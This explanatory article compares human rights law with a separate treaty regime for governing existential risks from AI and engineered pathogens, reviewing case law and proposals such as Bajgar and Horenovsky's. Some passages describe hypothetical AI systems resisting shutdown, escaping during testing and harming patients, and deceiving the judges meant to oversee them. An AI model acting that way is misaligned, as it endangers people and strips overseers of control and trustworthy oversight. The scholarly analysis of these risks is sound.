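# Human rights law or a separate legal regime for existential risks from emerging technologies

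## What existential risk, human rights law and a treaty regime are

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Asteroids and volcanoes pose such risks, but most people who study the subject worry more about technologies that humans are building, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens. No treaty deals with existential risks as a class. International lawyers who want the law to guard against these risks disagree about whether to use human rights law or a separate regime. Human rights law consists of the treaties, customary rules, courts and monitoring bodies that protect individuals, chiefly against states. A separate regime is a treaty or set of treaties that states make for one problem, with its own rules and institutions, as they did for the ozone layer and for chemical weapons.

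### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), whose article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* appeared in *Global Policy* in 2013. It counts a risk as existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second part of the definition covers outcomes that humanity survives. Bostrom's examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a stable global regime that permanently blocks technological change. Philosophers still disagree about the wording, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to refer to lost potential or lost expected value.

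The right to life is clearly relevant to extinction. It is much less clear whether it is relevant to an existential outcome that does not involve death, such as a healthy population living permanently under a bad world government. A legal claim about that case would probably have to rely on other rights.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a worldwide scale that humanity could survive. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. They acknowledge that this figure is arbitrary and mention an alternative of a quarter. The Black Death qualifies, but Covid-19, which killed between 7 and 20 million people, and the influenza of 1918, which killed at most 5.4% of the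 people then alive, fall short of both thresholds.

An AI system would cause an existential catastrophe if it became more capable than its makers, pursued aims they never intended and could not be stopped, so that humanity died out or permanently lost control of its future. A global catastrophe from AI might be an automated cyberattack on power grids and food distribution across several continents, after which hundreds of millions starve and the survivors rebuild. An engineered pathogen that left no viable human population anywhere would be an existential catastrophe, while one that escaped from a laboratory and killed a tenth of humanity before it stopped spreading would be a global one.

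Bostrom uses a comparison from fellow philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why extinction should be distinguished from other global catastrophes. Parfit thought a nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity would be far worse than peace, but that the difference between killing 99% and killing 100% would be much greater, because only extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. There is a simpler reason to make the distinction in law. Survivors of a global catastrophe could sue, and might still have courts to hear them, but extinction would leave no claimants or courts, so the law can only act beforehand.

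### How human rights law works

Modern human rights law dates from the years after the Second World War. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, but lawyers widely accept that some of its contents, such as the ban on torture, now bind states as customary law (rules that arise from what states do in the belief that the law requires it). Two treaties of 1966 put most of the Declaration into binding form. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as life, liberty and fair trial, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers rights such as health, work and education. The United Nations (2012) counts these among nine core treaties; the other seven deal with racial discrimination, women, torture, children, migrant workers, disability and enforced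 disappearance. Europe, the Americas and Africa also have their own regional treaties and courts.

Human rights law imposes duties that states owe to people. A company that endangers lives does not itself breach the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the state that failed to control the company may. Some of a state's duties are negative, meaning that it must not do certain things, such as kill arbitrarily, torture or censor. Others, called positive obligations, require it to act to protect a right, including against private parties.

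The fullest account of states' duties under the right to life is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the experts who monitor the Covenant. It says that states owe "due diligence", meaning reasonable care, judged by their conduct rather than the result. They must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and firms, unless those measures would impose disproportionate burdens on the state. A state can be in breach even if nobody dies. Its duty extends to companies on its territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives abroad, and it should draw up disaster plans for events such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks. These duties seem well suited to dangerous technologies. However, a general comment is a committee's interpretation of a treaty, so it carries weight with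 courts but does not bind states as the treaty itself does.

Economic and social rights impose looser duties. Under the second Covenant, a state must take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards fully realising rights such as the right to health, which covers the control of epidemic disease. Poor states are therefore required to do less than rich ones at any given time, but every state must start at once.

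Most rights also have limits. Even the right to life forbids only *arbitrary* killing, so strictly necessary force in self-defence does not violate it. A state may restrict privacy, movement and expression through laws that serve a legitimate aim, such as public health, and go no further than necessary. In a grave public emergency, it may temporarily suspend some rights (called derogation), but never the right to life. Human rights law can therefore require a government to control a dangerous technology while limiting how it does so.

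Each core human rights treaty has a treaty body, a committee of independent experts that checks whether states comply. A state submits its first report a year or two after joining and further reports usually every four or five years. The committee questions the state's delegation and publishes recommendations. The United Nations describes this exchange as a "constructive dialogue" and concedes that the committees "have no means of enforcing their recommendations". A state that has joined all nine treaties must submit more than twenty reports in a decade, and some states report late or never.

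Individuals can complain to most of the committees, subject to conditions set out in a separate guide (United Nations, 2013). The state must have joined the treaty and separately accepted the committee's power to hear complaints. The complainant must be a victim, someone "personally and directly affected", and not a citizen who objects to a policy in general. The complaint must concern a right that the treaty protects, and the same matter must not have gone to another international body. The complainant must also have exhausted domestic remedies, which means pursuing the claim to the highest available national authority, unless the proceedings drag on unreasonably or plainly could not help. While a case is pending, the committee can ask the state not to take an irreversible step, typically an execution or a deportation.

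According to the ISHR Academy's *Individual communications*, a training guide from a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, eight committees can hear complaints. Together they decide about 250 a year, and each complaint takes at least three to five years. States are expected to carry out the decisions, but nobody can force them to. The regional courts give binding judgments, though they too set conditions on who may bring a case.

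### How a treaty regime works

Human rights treaties are treaties too, so a separate regime for existential risks would differ from them in design. In a regime for a single problem, governments mostly owe duties to one another, and they build institutions around what they want to control.

States seldom agree on the details of a treaty regime at the outset. A common solution is a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The ozone treaties are the standard example. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised little more than to cooperate and share research. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they set limits on particular chemicals and dates for cutting them. The parties meet regularly to review the science and tighten the schedule, and a permanent secretariat collects their data and prepares the meetings.

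AI already has one framework convention, on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it does not specifically address existential risk. They also quote its explanatory report, which describes the principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality". Framework conventions are normally this general, so the test of this one is whether protocols, or something like them, follow.

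Verification means checking, by inspection or monitoring, that parties keep to a treaty. Regimes differ widely in how they do this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare their relevant plants and stocks, and inspectors from a standing organisation in The Hague visit them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a government that hosts the most dangerous laboratory or the most advanced AI company can stay out. Some regimes soften this by having states consent in advance to later changes. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, accept that a large enough majority may speed up the required cuts for everyone. Many arms treaties let a party leave at a few months' notice, whereas the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause. But human rights law also depends on consent.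 Of the two leading countries in AI, China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it, and the United States has ratified it without accepting individual complaints.

### Four tasks

Governing existential risk, whether through human rights law or a separate regime, involves at least four tasks: establishing a duty (why a state must act, and to whom it owes the action), setting technical rules, checking compliance, and providing a remedy to those harmed.

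Existing law is already spread out in this way. In a conference talk, *The Public International Law Perspective on Evaluating Existential Risks* (2019), the international lawyer Silja Vöneky found that environmental law, the law of the sea, the laws of war, human rights law and general international law all contain tools for assessing catastrophic risks, with many gaps between them. Sundaram and Mani describe governance that addresses one hazard at a time, often without clear means of enforcement, and think it "almost impossible to state with certainty" who would bear the duties. In a parallel from climate change, *Challenges to Protecting the Right to Health under the Climate Change Regime* (2021) finds that the climate treaties are poorly suited to protecting health and the right to health is poorly suited to protecting the climate.

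Suppose a private laboratory alters an influenza virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals, hoping to learn which natural strains to watch, and the government knows about the work or ought to. Under the Human Rights Committee's reading of the right to life, the government must do something because a private body is creating a foreseeable threat to life. A state that has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights arguably has this duty already, without a new treaty.

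But nobody can work out from the right to life what air pressure the laboratory needs or which experiments should require a licence. Biologists and engineers can put such rules in a technical annex and revise them as the science changes, but judges are badly placed to do so. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, studied the attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that critics feared might destroy the Earth. An outside reviewer of such a dispute may have to assess science that only a small community of experts understands, and then has to rely on the people under review. The probability of disaster may also be impossible to estimate, which tempts a court to dismiss the claim as speculative. A judge in a case about a novel virus could easily face both problems.

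Someone has to go inside the laboratory to check it. Inspectors with a right of entry might find an unlicensed freezer that a committee will miss if it only reads a government's report every few years.

Then suppose the virus infects a technician, who carries it home, and a neighbour dies. The neighbour's family will want an investigation and compensation. Human rights law provides for both, since the Committee requires states to investigate potentially unlawful deaths and to make full reparation where they find a violation. The Biological Weapons Convention sets obligations between governments, so the family cannot bring a claim under it.

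These bodies of law still overlap. The same general comment obliges states to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and InDepthNews reported that the Committee cited the Biological Weapons Convention in a footnote as one of the treaties that contribute to that obligation.

Lawyers have taken three broad positions on the roles of human rights law and a separate treaty regime. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life, together with the precautionary principle, already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. Others want treaties made specifically for these risks. They can draw on *AI Challenges and the Inadequacy of Human Rights Protections* (2021), which covers AI harms in general and seeks to break the "monopoly" of human rights over how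 the law deals with harm and suffering. The third position, between these two, is a separate treaty based on human rights. Vöneky (2018) opened up this idea in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* by asking whether binding human rights are pillars of a governance regime with several layers.

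## The view that human rights law already obliges states to act

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, have worked out this view in detail. They write about extinction caused by AI, though much of their reasoning would apply to engineered pathogens too. The argument has five steps:

1. AI poses a risk of human extinction. Nobody knows how large the risk is, but it is above zero.
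2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it applies outside environmental law.
3. The right to life requires states to protect life as well as to refrain from killing.
4. That duty covers threats that are uncertain, that are not imminent and that cross borders.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Druzin and colleagues propose reading the precautionary principle into the human right to life, because each body of law has something the other lacks. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not wait for proof of a danger before acting, but it would be hard to find an international tribunal with the power to apply that principle to AI. Human rights law has courts and committees that hear complaints, but most of their cases concern dangers that nobody disputes.

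### The risk of extinction

Druzin and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out AI killing everyone, not that it probably will. They give the usual reasons from AI safety. Programmers find it hard to specify a goal so completely that a machine cannot satisfy it in some harmful way. Whatever its goal, a capable system would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both would help it succeed. If it became more capable than the people overseeing it, they might not get a second attempt. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

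But a probability above zero is not enough to justify a legal duty, because almost any new technology has some chance of causing a disaster, including the Large Hadron Collider, which critics tried to stop. Courts and committees require more. The UN Human Rights Committee requires a threat to be "reasonably foreseeable". The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea looks for "plausible indications of potential risks", and the EU's Court of Justice, in a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, referred to "serious scientific information".

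A better premise would be that many qualified people take the risk seriously and can describe how it would come about. AI probably meets that standard. Druzin and colleagues list people who are worried, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments have acknowledged the risk too. In September 2023 the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A government that has said this will struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen the threat.

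### What precaution requires

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that states should not postpone cost-effective measures "to prevent environmental degradation". Because this wording refers only to the environment, it is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the principle to AI.

Druzin and colleagues answer that the precautionary principle has already spread beyond environmental law. Treaties on chemicals and on genetically modified organisms contain it, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety lets governments take provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. The EU's General Court has applied it to health and consumer safety as well as the environment. They add that the principle was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable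 development".

Their footnotes cite the opposing authorities. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body wrote that the status of the precautionary principle outside environmental law was unsettled. In 2006 a WTO panel on biotech products found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary international law. The international lawyer Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. Even within that field, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards customary status in 2011, although it took a firmer line in its 2024 climate opinion. Extending the principle to AI is therefore an argument by analogy, though a sensible one, because the reason for precaution (that proof may come too late) does not depend on whether the danger is a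 pollutant. But as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, the human rights system has yet to deal with AI as an existential risk.

Lawyers also disagree about what the principle requires. On the weakest reading, it only permits a state to act. A government that restricted AI products could defend itself in a trade dispute by citing a respectable minority of scientists, as the Appellate Body allowed in a 2001 case about asbestos. This would help governments that already want to regulate, but it would not oblige others to do so.

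A stronger reading treats precaution as part of due diligence, and the best authority for it is a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring mining contractors must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, even where the evidence about its scope is insufficient. A state that disregarded plausible indications of risk would breach its duty. Deep-sea mining resembles AI quite closely, because contractors use a new technology with poorly understood effects and a state is responsible for supervising them. But states sponsoring seabed mining have accepted particular duties under the law of the sea, and no comparable treaty exists for AI.

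On the strongest reading, anyone who wants to carry out a hazardous activity must first prove that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI because developers hold most of the relevant information. Judge Weeramantry reasoned similarly in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests. However, in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, the International Court of Justice did not accept that a precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, although it accepted that the approach might help in interpreting the treaty between the two countries.

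Druzin and colleagues mention *Pulp Mills* only in a footnote, and concede in the text that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. Their case for a duty to regulate AI does not depend on reversal, since the due diligence reading is enough to support it. They cannot, however, derive from existing law their more ambitious proposal that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the potential harms, including existential ones. A state could adopt that rule, but it would be going beyond anything an international court has required.

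### Costs and benefits

The legal scholar John McGinnis thinks that regulating AI for existential risk now would be a mistake. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and large, while experts disagree about whether the existential danger is real, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing for a technology policy think tank, similarly warn that precaution would slow innovation and economic growth.

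Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and does not require a government to show that the benefits of safety exceed the costs. On waiting for proof, they quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" on behalf of the small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations.

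Druzin and colleagues also conclude that Cass Sunstein's reasoning in *Laws of Fear* (2005), one of McGinnis's own sources, supports regulating AI. The book is among the best-known attacks on the precautionary principle, which Sunstein thinks can paralyse governments because regulation creates risks too. But he makes an exception, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases he favours a large margin of safety.

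AI may not fit Sunstein's exception, since Druzin and colleagues themselves cite researchers who put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more. The exception applies if such figures are only guesses. If they are real probabilities, it does not apply, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then justify very expensive precautions, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction is enormous. McGinnis can avoid both conclusions only by showing that the risk is tiny or that regulation would do little to reduce it, and disagreement among experts shows neither.

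His objection is stronger against particular measures. AI may also save lives, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use it to protect the right to life, for instance against outbreaks of disease. A government that banned all advanced AI would have to explain why the lives it hoped to protect outweighed those it might fail to save. Sunstein was advising regulators on good policy, so the book helps to show that precaution is reasonable but not that international law requires it.

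### The duty to protect life

The European Convention on Human Rights, like the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects the right to life. According to *Asserting the Right to Life*, an article on industrial accidents, the European Court of Human Rights first clearly stated in *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), a case about family life, that states may have positive obligations to act. Later judgments applied the idea to threats to life.

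The most restrictive of these is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family complained that the police had failed to stop him. The Court set out what is now called the *Osman* test, under which a state breaches its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, that one or more identified people faced a "real and immediate risk" of being killed by someone else, and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. The judges added that "not every claimed risk to life" creates a duty to intervene, because the police have limited resources and cannot predict everything people do. They found no breach of the right to life.

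A claim about extinction from AI would probably fail this test. The potential victims are everyone, rather than the identified individuals the Court had in mind, and few people would call the risk immediate in the way a gunman's threat is.

*Osman* is about when the police must step in to protect someone. The Court has been less restrictive about the duty to have adequate laws, which does not depend on knowing in advance who might be killed. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried more than ten houses in waste, killing relatives of the man who brought the case. The Court held that a state must have laws and administrative arrangements that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, it must have rules suited to the activity that cover "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". It must also inform the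 public of the risks and have ways of finding faults in the technical process. If people die, it must investigate independently and be able to impose criminal penalties.

The Court applied similar reasoning to a natural disaster in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008). Mudslides killed eight people in the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000, after officials had left a damaged dam unrepaired and had set up no warning posts. Druzin and colleagues use the case to show that the duty applies even where no human causes the threat. It would then cover an AI system that was no longer under anyone's control. The Court also said that states deserve more leeway when responding to natural events than when regulating dangerous human activities, which helps Druzin and colleagues because building AI is a human activity.

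The facts of these cases are less helpful to this view. Two years before the explosion in Istanbul, experts had reported that the tip had no means of preventing one. The Court called this information "a decisive factor" and noted that nobody disputed that the danger was real and immediate. In Tyrnauz, mudslides came regularly in summer, and officials received four warnings in the year before the disaster. Both dangers also had known remedies. The tip needed ventilation, and Tyrnauz needed a repaired dam and people in the mountains to watch for mudslides. AI researchers disagree about how serious the danger from AI is, and there is no agreed remedy for it.

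Much depends on whether a court would classify advanced AI development as a dangerous activity. If it did, the duty to license and supervise it would follow fairly easily from *Öneryıldız*. A government's lawyers would reply that computer programs, unlike waste tips, are not dangerous by nature. That would be harder to argue about a system that had already helped someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. For a system that has not yet done harm, the claim that the state has this duty would need to rely on the precautionary principle.

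### Uncertain, distant and cross-border threats

The UN Human Rights Committee uses a broader test than the one in *Osman*. Its General comment No. 36 requires states to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats". The comment cites *Osman* in a footnote about due diligence but leaves out its requirements that the threat be immediate and the victims identifiable. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, said during the drafting that states have to deal with the causes of a violation and cannot wait to intervene "at the very last minute". The Committee has since examined a danger from rising seas that was ten to fifteen years away.

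The general comment also mentions precaution directly, but in weak terms. Its paragraph on the environment ends with a list of things states "should" do, the last of which is to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach". Shany presented an amended version of draft text on climate change after members had proposed revisions (UN Human Rights Committee, 2018). The final version of the paragraph describes environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development as threats to present and future generations, but does not mention AI or technology in general.

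A better precedent for AI comes three paragraphs later, where the Committee discusses autonomous weapons. In its view, states should not develop and put into operation weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. Someone would have to show beforehand that such a weapon is lawful, which is close to the reversed burden of proof that the judges in *Pulp Mills* declined to impose. The passage covers only weapons and is a non-binding opinion, but it shows that the Committee is willing to apply a precautionary rule to a form of AI before it has killed anyone.

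The Inter-American Court has linked precaution to the right to life more plainly than any other human rights court. In its 2017 Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, it held that states must act in keeping with the precautionary principle to protect life where there may be serious and irreversible environmental damage, "even in the absence of scientific certainty". Druzin and colleagues need nearly the same rule, applied to AI instead of the environment. But the opinion's reach is limited because it is advisory and comes from a regional court, and the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights.

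Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which concerned a gold-processing plant that used cyanide. The European Court of Human Rights invoked the precautionary principle and found that Romania had failed to assess the risks properly or to inform the public. But it decided the case under the right to private and family life, so *Tătar* is not direct authority on the right to life. The difference is fairly small, because the Court had said in *Budayeva* that a state's duties under the two rights largely overlap for dangerous activities, and that principles from one can help in applying the other.

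Of these authorities, only the Committee's passage on autonomous weapons applies precaution to the right to life outside environmental matters. Druzin and colleagues justify applying it more widely by the principle of effectiveness, under which courts interpret rights so that they protect people in practice. A right to life that did not cover grave but uncertain threats would be useless against those that leave no time to respond once they become certain. A court could accept this argument without overruling the cases above. It could also refuse, as the European Court did in 1997 when people living near a Swiss nuclear plant could not show that they faced a specific and imminent danger.

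The cross-border step is easier. The Inter-American Court held in the same opinion that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity began in its territory or under its control. The UN Human Rights Committee has a similar rule, but the impact on lives abroad must be "direct". That requirement might be hard to meet if, for example, a company published a model and a stranger in another country modified it before it did harm.

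When the risk is human extinction, a state could hardly avoid the duty to act by pointing to borders, since its own population would die too. Borders matter more for deciding which foreigners can complain, and for catastrophes that harm other countries but spare the one where the developer is based.

### The position of private companies

Private companies build most of the advanced AI systems that worry Druzin and colleagues, but the Covenant's duties apply to states. If a government laboratory created a system that killed people, the state could be responsible for an arbitrary deprivation of life, but a company that did the same would not itself violate the Covenant.

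Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to human rights abuses and address any that occur. But the principles are soft law, so a company is not legally liable for ignoring them. Druzin and colleagues think that international law may one day impose human rights duties on corporations, but accept that it has not done so yet.

Proponents of this view argue that the state must regulate private companies, and existing law firmly supports them. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the court in *Öneryıldız* applied the duty to protect life to any activity, "whether public or not", that could put life at stake. The UN Human Rights Committee expects "continuous supervision" of private bodies such as hospitals, transport companies and security firms. It would be strange to require a government to supervise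 a transport company but not a laboratory whose own managers warned of extinction.

This answer has a practical weakness, because it depends entirely on the host state. If the government is unwilling to regulate, or fears that the company will move elsewhere, people at risk have no international human rights claim against the company. They can complain only about the government, and only if it has accepted a complaints procedure.

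### A state that hosts an AI developer

Suppose a company in a country that has joined the Covenant is preparing to train a frontier AI system, meaning one at least as capable as the best existing systems. Some of its scientists fear they will lose control of it, while others think the fear is absurd. The government has read both opinions, and nobody has been harmed.

If Druzin and colleagues are right, the government must begin by assessing the risk. The EU courts' case law on precaution, which offers some guidance, requires authorities to identify the possible harms of a new product, examine them in light of the latest research and act if serious uncertainty remains. Since the company holds most of the evidence, the government would need legal powers to obtain test results and question staff. It could not fulfil its duty by accepting the company's assurance of safety.

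It would then need a licensing system. Under *Öneryıldız*, the rules for a dangerous activity must cover how it is set up, operated and secured. For AI this could mean requiring permission before a large training run, protecting the finished model from theft and restricting its network access during tests. After licensing a company, the government would have to keep supervising it, using officials who understood the technology well enough to find faults in the company's procedures. The public would be entitled to some information about the risks, though the government could reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker.

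Precaution would also require the government to work with other states. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, about a nuclear fuel plant on the English coast, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Britain and Ireland to exchange information about risks and find ways to deal with them. A state hosting a frontier AI developer could be expected to tell its neighbours about a dangerous test result.

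Now suppose the system gets out during testing and disables a hospital's computers, and several patients die. The state must investigate independently and, if the evidence justifies it, prosecute. Druzin and colleagues argue that developers should not escape blame by saying their system was too complex to predict. If they knew they could not predict it and went ahead anyway, their responsibility should be greater.

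The duty to investigate is less clear if engineers regain control of the system before anyone is hurt. The UN Human Rights Committee requires investigations of serious risks that never materialised, but only where someone used potentially lethal force. A rule requiring companies to report near misses would have to come from ordinary legislation, as part of the system of supervision.

The right to life still leaves the main regulatory choices open, including how capable a system must be before it needs a licence, what tests it must pass, and whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable. In *Budayeva* the European Court of Human Rights repeated that the state may, in principle, choose its means, and that a state which neglects one measure may still meet its duty by another. Druzin and colleagues expressly leave the form of regulation to later work.

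Several different laws might therefore be enough. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause critical harm and to build in a way to shut them down. The Council of Europe's AI convention calls on governments to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty and reports that many researchers think advanced AI gets less oversight than other high-risk sectors.

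A court would find it easiest to condemn a government that did nothing. Russia had done roughly that in *Budayeva*, where the judges looked for alternative precautions and concluded that the authorities had taken "no measures at all". A government that had followed expert advice and passed a weak licensing law would be much harder to fault, even if the law did little to reduce the risk of extinction.

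The duty also doesn't remove governments' main reason for doing nothing. Druzin and colleagues describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country would be safer if all slowed down but each loses by slowing down alone. Human rights law binds each state separately and gives it no assurance that its rivals will comply. A government could even argue that giving up a military or commercial advantage alone would be a disproportionate burden, which the Committee's test does not require it to bear.

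## The view that human rights offer wide acceptance and flexible rules

The right to life leaves governments to decide how to regulate AI. Some supporters of human rights law think this generality is an advantage, because nobody can write detailed rules against unforeseen harms. They also point out that governments already accept human rights, at least formally, so an agreement based on them would not have to start from nothing. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) bases a plan for regulating AI on these two points. Bajgar was an AI researcher at Oxford and Horenovsky a legal scholar at Charles University in Prague.

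### General principles in place of detailed rules

The plan begins with a problem in AI design. A capable system given a narrow instruction may satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. For example, a robot told to keep a house clean might keep the inhabitants out. Regulators face the same problem, since a law that lists forbidden acts will miss the ones its drafters did not imagine. *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a short version of the argument by the same two writers, adds that future harms may come too fast for legislators to address one at a time.

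Some AI safety researchers want to teach AI systems all human values. Bajgar and Horenovsky think no regulator could require this, because people disagree about values within countries as well as between them. They propose negative rights instead, such as the rights to life, security and property, and the right not to be tortured. They leave out positive rights because they see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or a pension. The negative rights would limit how a system may pursue its goal, whatever that goal is.

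Bajgar and Horenovsky expect governments to agree on these limits without agreeing on the reasons for them. One country may protect life on religious grounds and another on political ones, but criminal law almost everywhere forbids killing, assault and theft. They also think that authoritarian governments, including those that abuse rights themselves, would not want machines to violate rights on their own.

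A phrase like "the right to life" is still too vague for an engineer. The proposed solution is to define compliance through courts, so that a behaviour respects human rights if a designated system of adjudication would rule that it does. The European Court of Human Rights works from a text as abstract as the Universal Declaration, yet it decides in each case whether a violation occurred. An AI system could learn from such decisions to predict how the judges would rule on its own plans, and drop those they would rule against.

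### A convention, its judges and liability for developers

An international convention would list the protected rights. The United Nations might oversee it, or a smaller group of states could start it and let others join. Because international bodies have little power over companies, national law would hold developers and operators accountable, and national or specialised courts would hear most cases. A dispute would reach the international level only if a state seemed to be breaking the convention or failing to enforce it. Bajgar and Horenovsky also suggest a specialised agency to monitor AI systems, with some latitude for national bodies where values differ.

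Developers would have a legal duty to prevent their systems from violating the listed rights, and would be liable if they failed. The Verfassungsblog article also covers misuse. A sufficiently powerful system should refuse to violate rights even when its user tells it to. Where that is impractical, the developer should warn users, who would then take on the responsibility. Standards bodies, auditors and private safety firms would write most of the technical rules, and human rights would apply in the background to cover anything those rules missed.

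Nobody could enforce liability after an extinction, so the proposal's more useful part is the check the AI system makes before it acts. The system would estimate how likely a plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be, then subtract a matching penalty from the plan's expected reward. It would reject any plan above a certain level of risk. That level cannot be zero, because almost every action carries some tiny risk and the system would then do almost nothing.

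Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty for a violation at R/p, where R is the largest reward the system could earn from its main task. They describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula fails under that definition. If p were 99%, the penalty would be barely larger than the reward, and the system would pursue the reward even at a 98% chance of violating the right. The formula works if p is instead the highest probability of a violation that the designers will tolerate. With p at one in a million, the penalty is a million times the largest reward, so any plan with a higher chance of a violation has an expected penalty greater than the reward it could earn.

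Even a one-in-a-million chance per decision may be far too high a limit for extinction. A system that made a million independent decisions at that limit would have a 63% chance of causing it. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention that Americans tolerate about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 vehicles, but think advanced AI may be able to do much better. Their scale gives heavier penalties for killing more people, but somebody would still have to choose the penalty for killing everyone.

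They acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that a system trained to satisfy judges has a reason to deceive or manipulate them. As partial remedies, they suggest giving the judges AI assistants and letting them reopen old decisions when better tools expose a deception, but they call the problem one of the main open challenges for their proposal. This problem is also close to what people fear when they talk about losing control of AI. The plan gives designers a goal, but it doesn't show how to get a system to pursue that goal if the system is more capable than they are.

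It also has gaps in coverage. Bajgar and Horenovsky set military AI aside, and they accept that AI could violate nobody's rights and still leave the world far short of what the technology might have offered. If that shortfall were drastic and permanent, it would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

### What has followed since 2022

At first, there was little evidence that AI systems could recognise human rights violations. Bajgar and Horenovsky asked GPT-3, an early language model, about a recommender algorithm that fed people conspiracy theories to make them more predictable. It answered that this violated the spirit of human rights, particularly freedom of thought.

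Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) have since tested this skill and others in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*. They wrote realistic scenarios, which human rights lawyers and practitioners checked, and asked models to identify the issue, recall the law, apply it and propose remedies. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored only about 50 to 57% overall. On questions with fixed answers, they did worst at detecting violations, the skill the 2022 plan depends on. But the pilot covered only the right to water, which is largely a positive right, and newer models have replaced all three. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current system would recognise a threat to life.

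*UDHRBench* (2026) compared four models' answers with the Universal Declaration and found few outright violations. The clearest failures concerned slavery and torture, which international law forbids without exception. Strict marking may partly explain these failures, since any exception counted as an error on those questions. The result is still awkward for Bajgar and Horenovsky, who treat the ban on torture as a rule that nobody may weigh against other interests.

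Bajgar and Horenovsky's idea now belongs to a wider field called legal alignment, which Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Researchers in this field want AI systems to follow the law as people must, as a minimum standard alongside other safety measures. Kolt and colleagues note that some legal concepts, such as intent, fit machines badly, and that a system working across borders has to determine whose law applies. They also cite recent statutes in California and New York that refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. These laws are quite close to what Bajgar and Horenovsky wanted, though they came from state legislatures rather than a convention.

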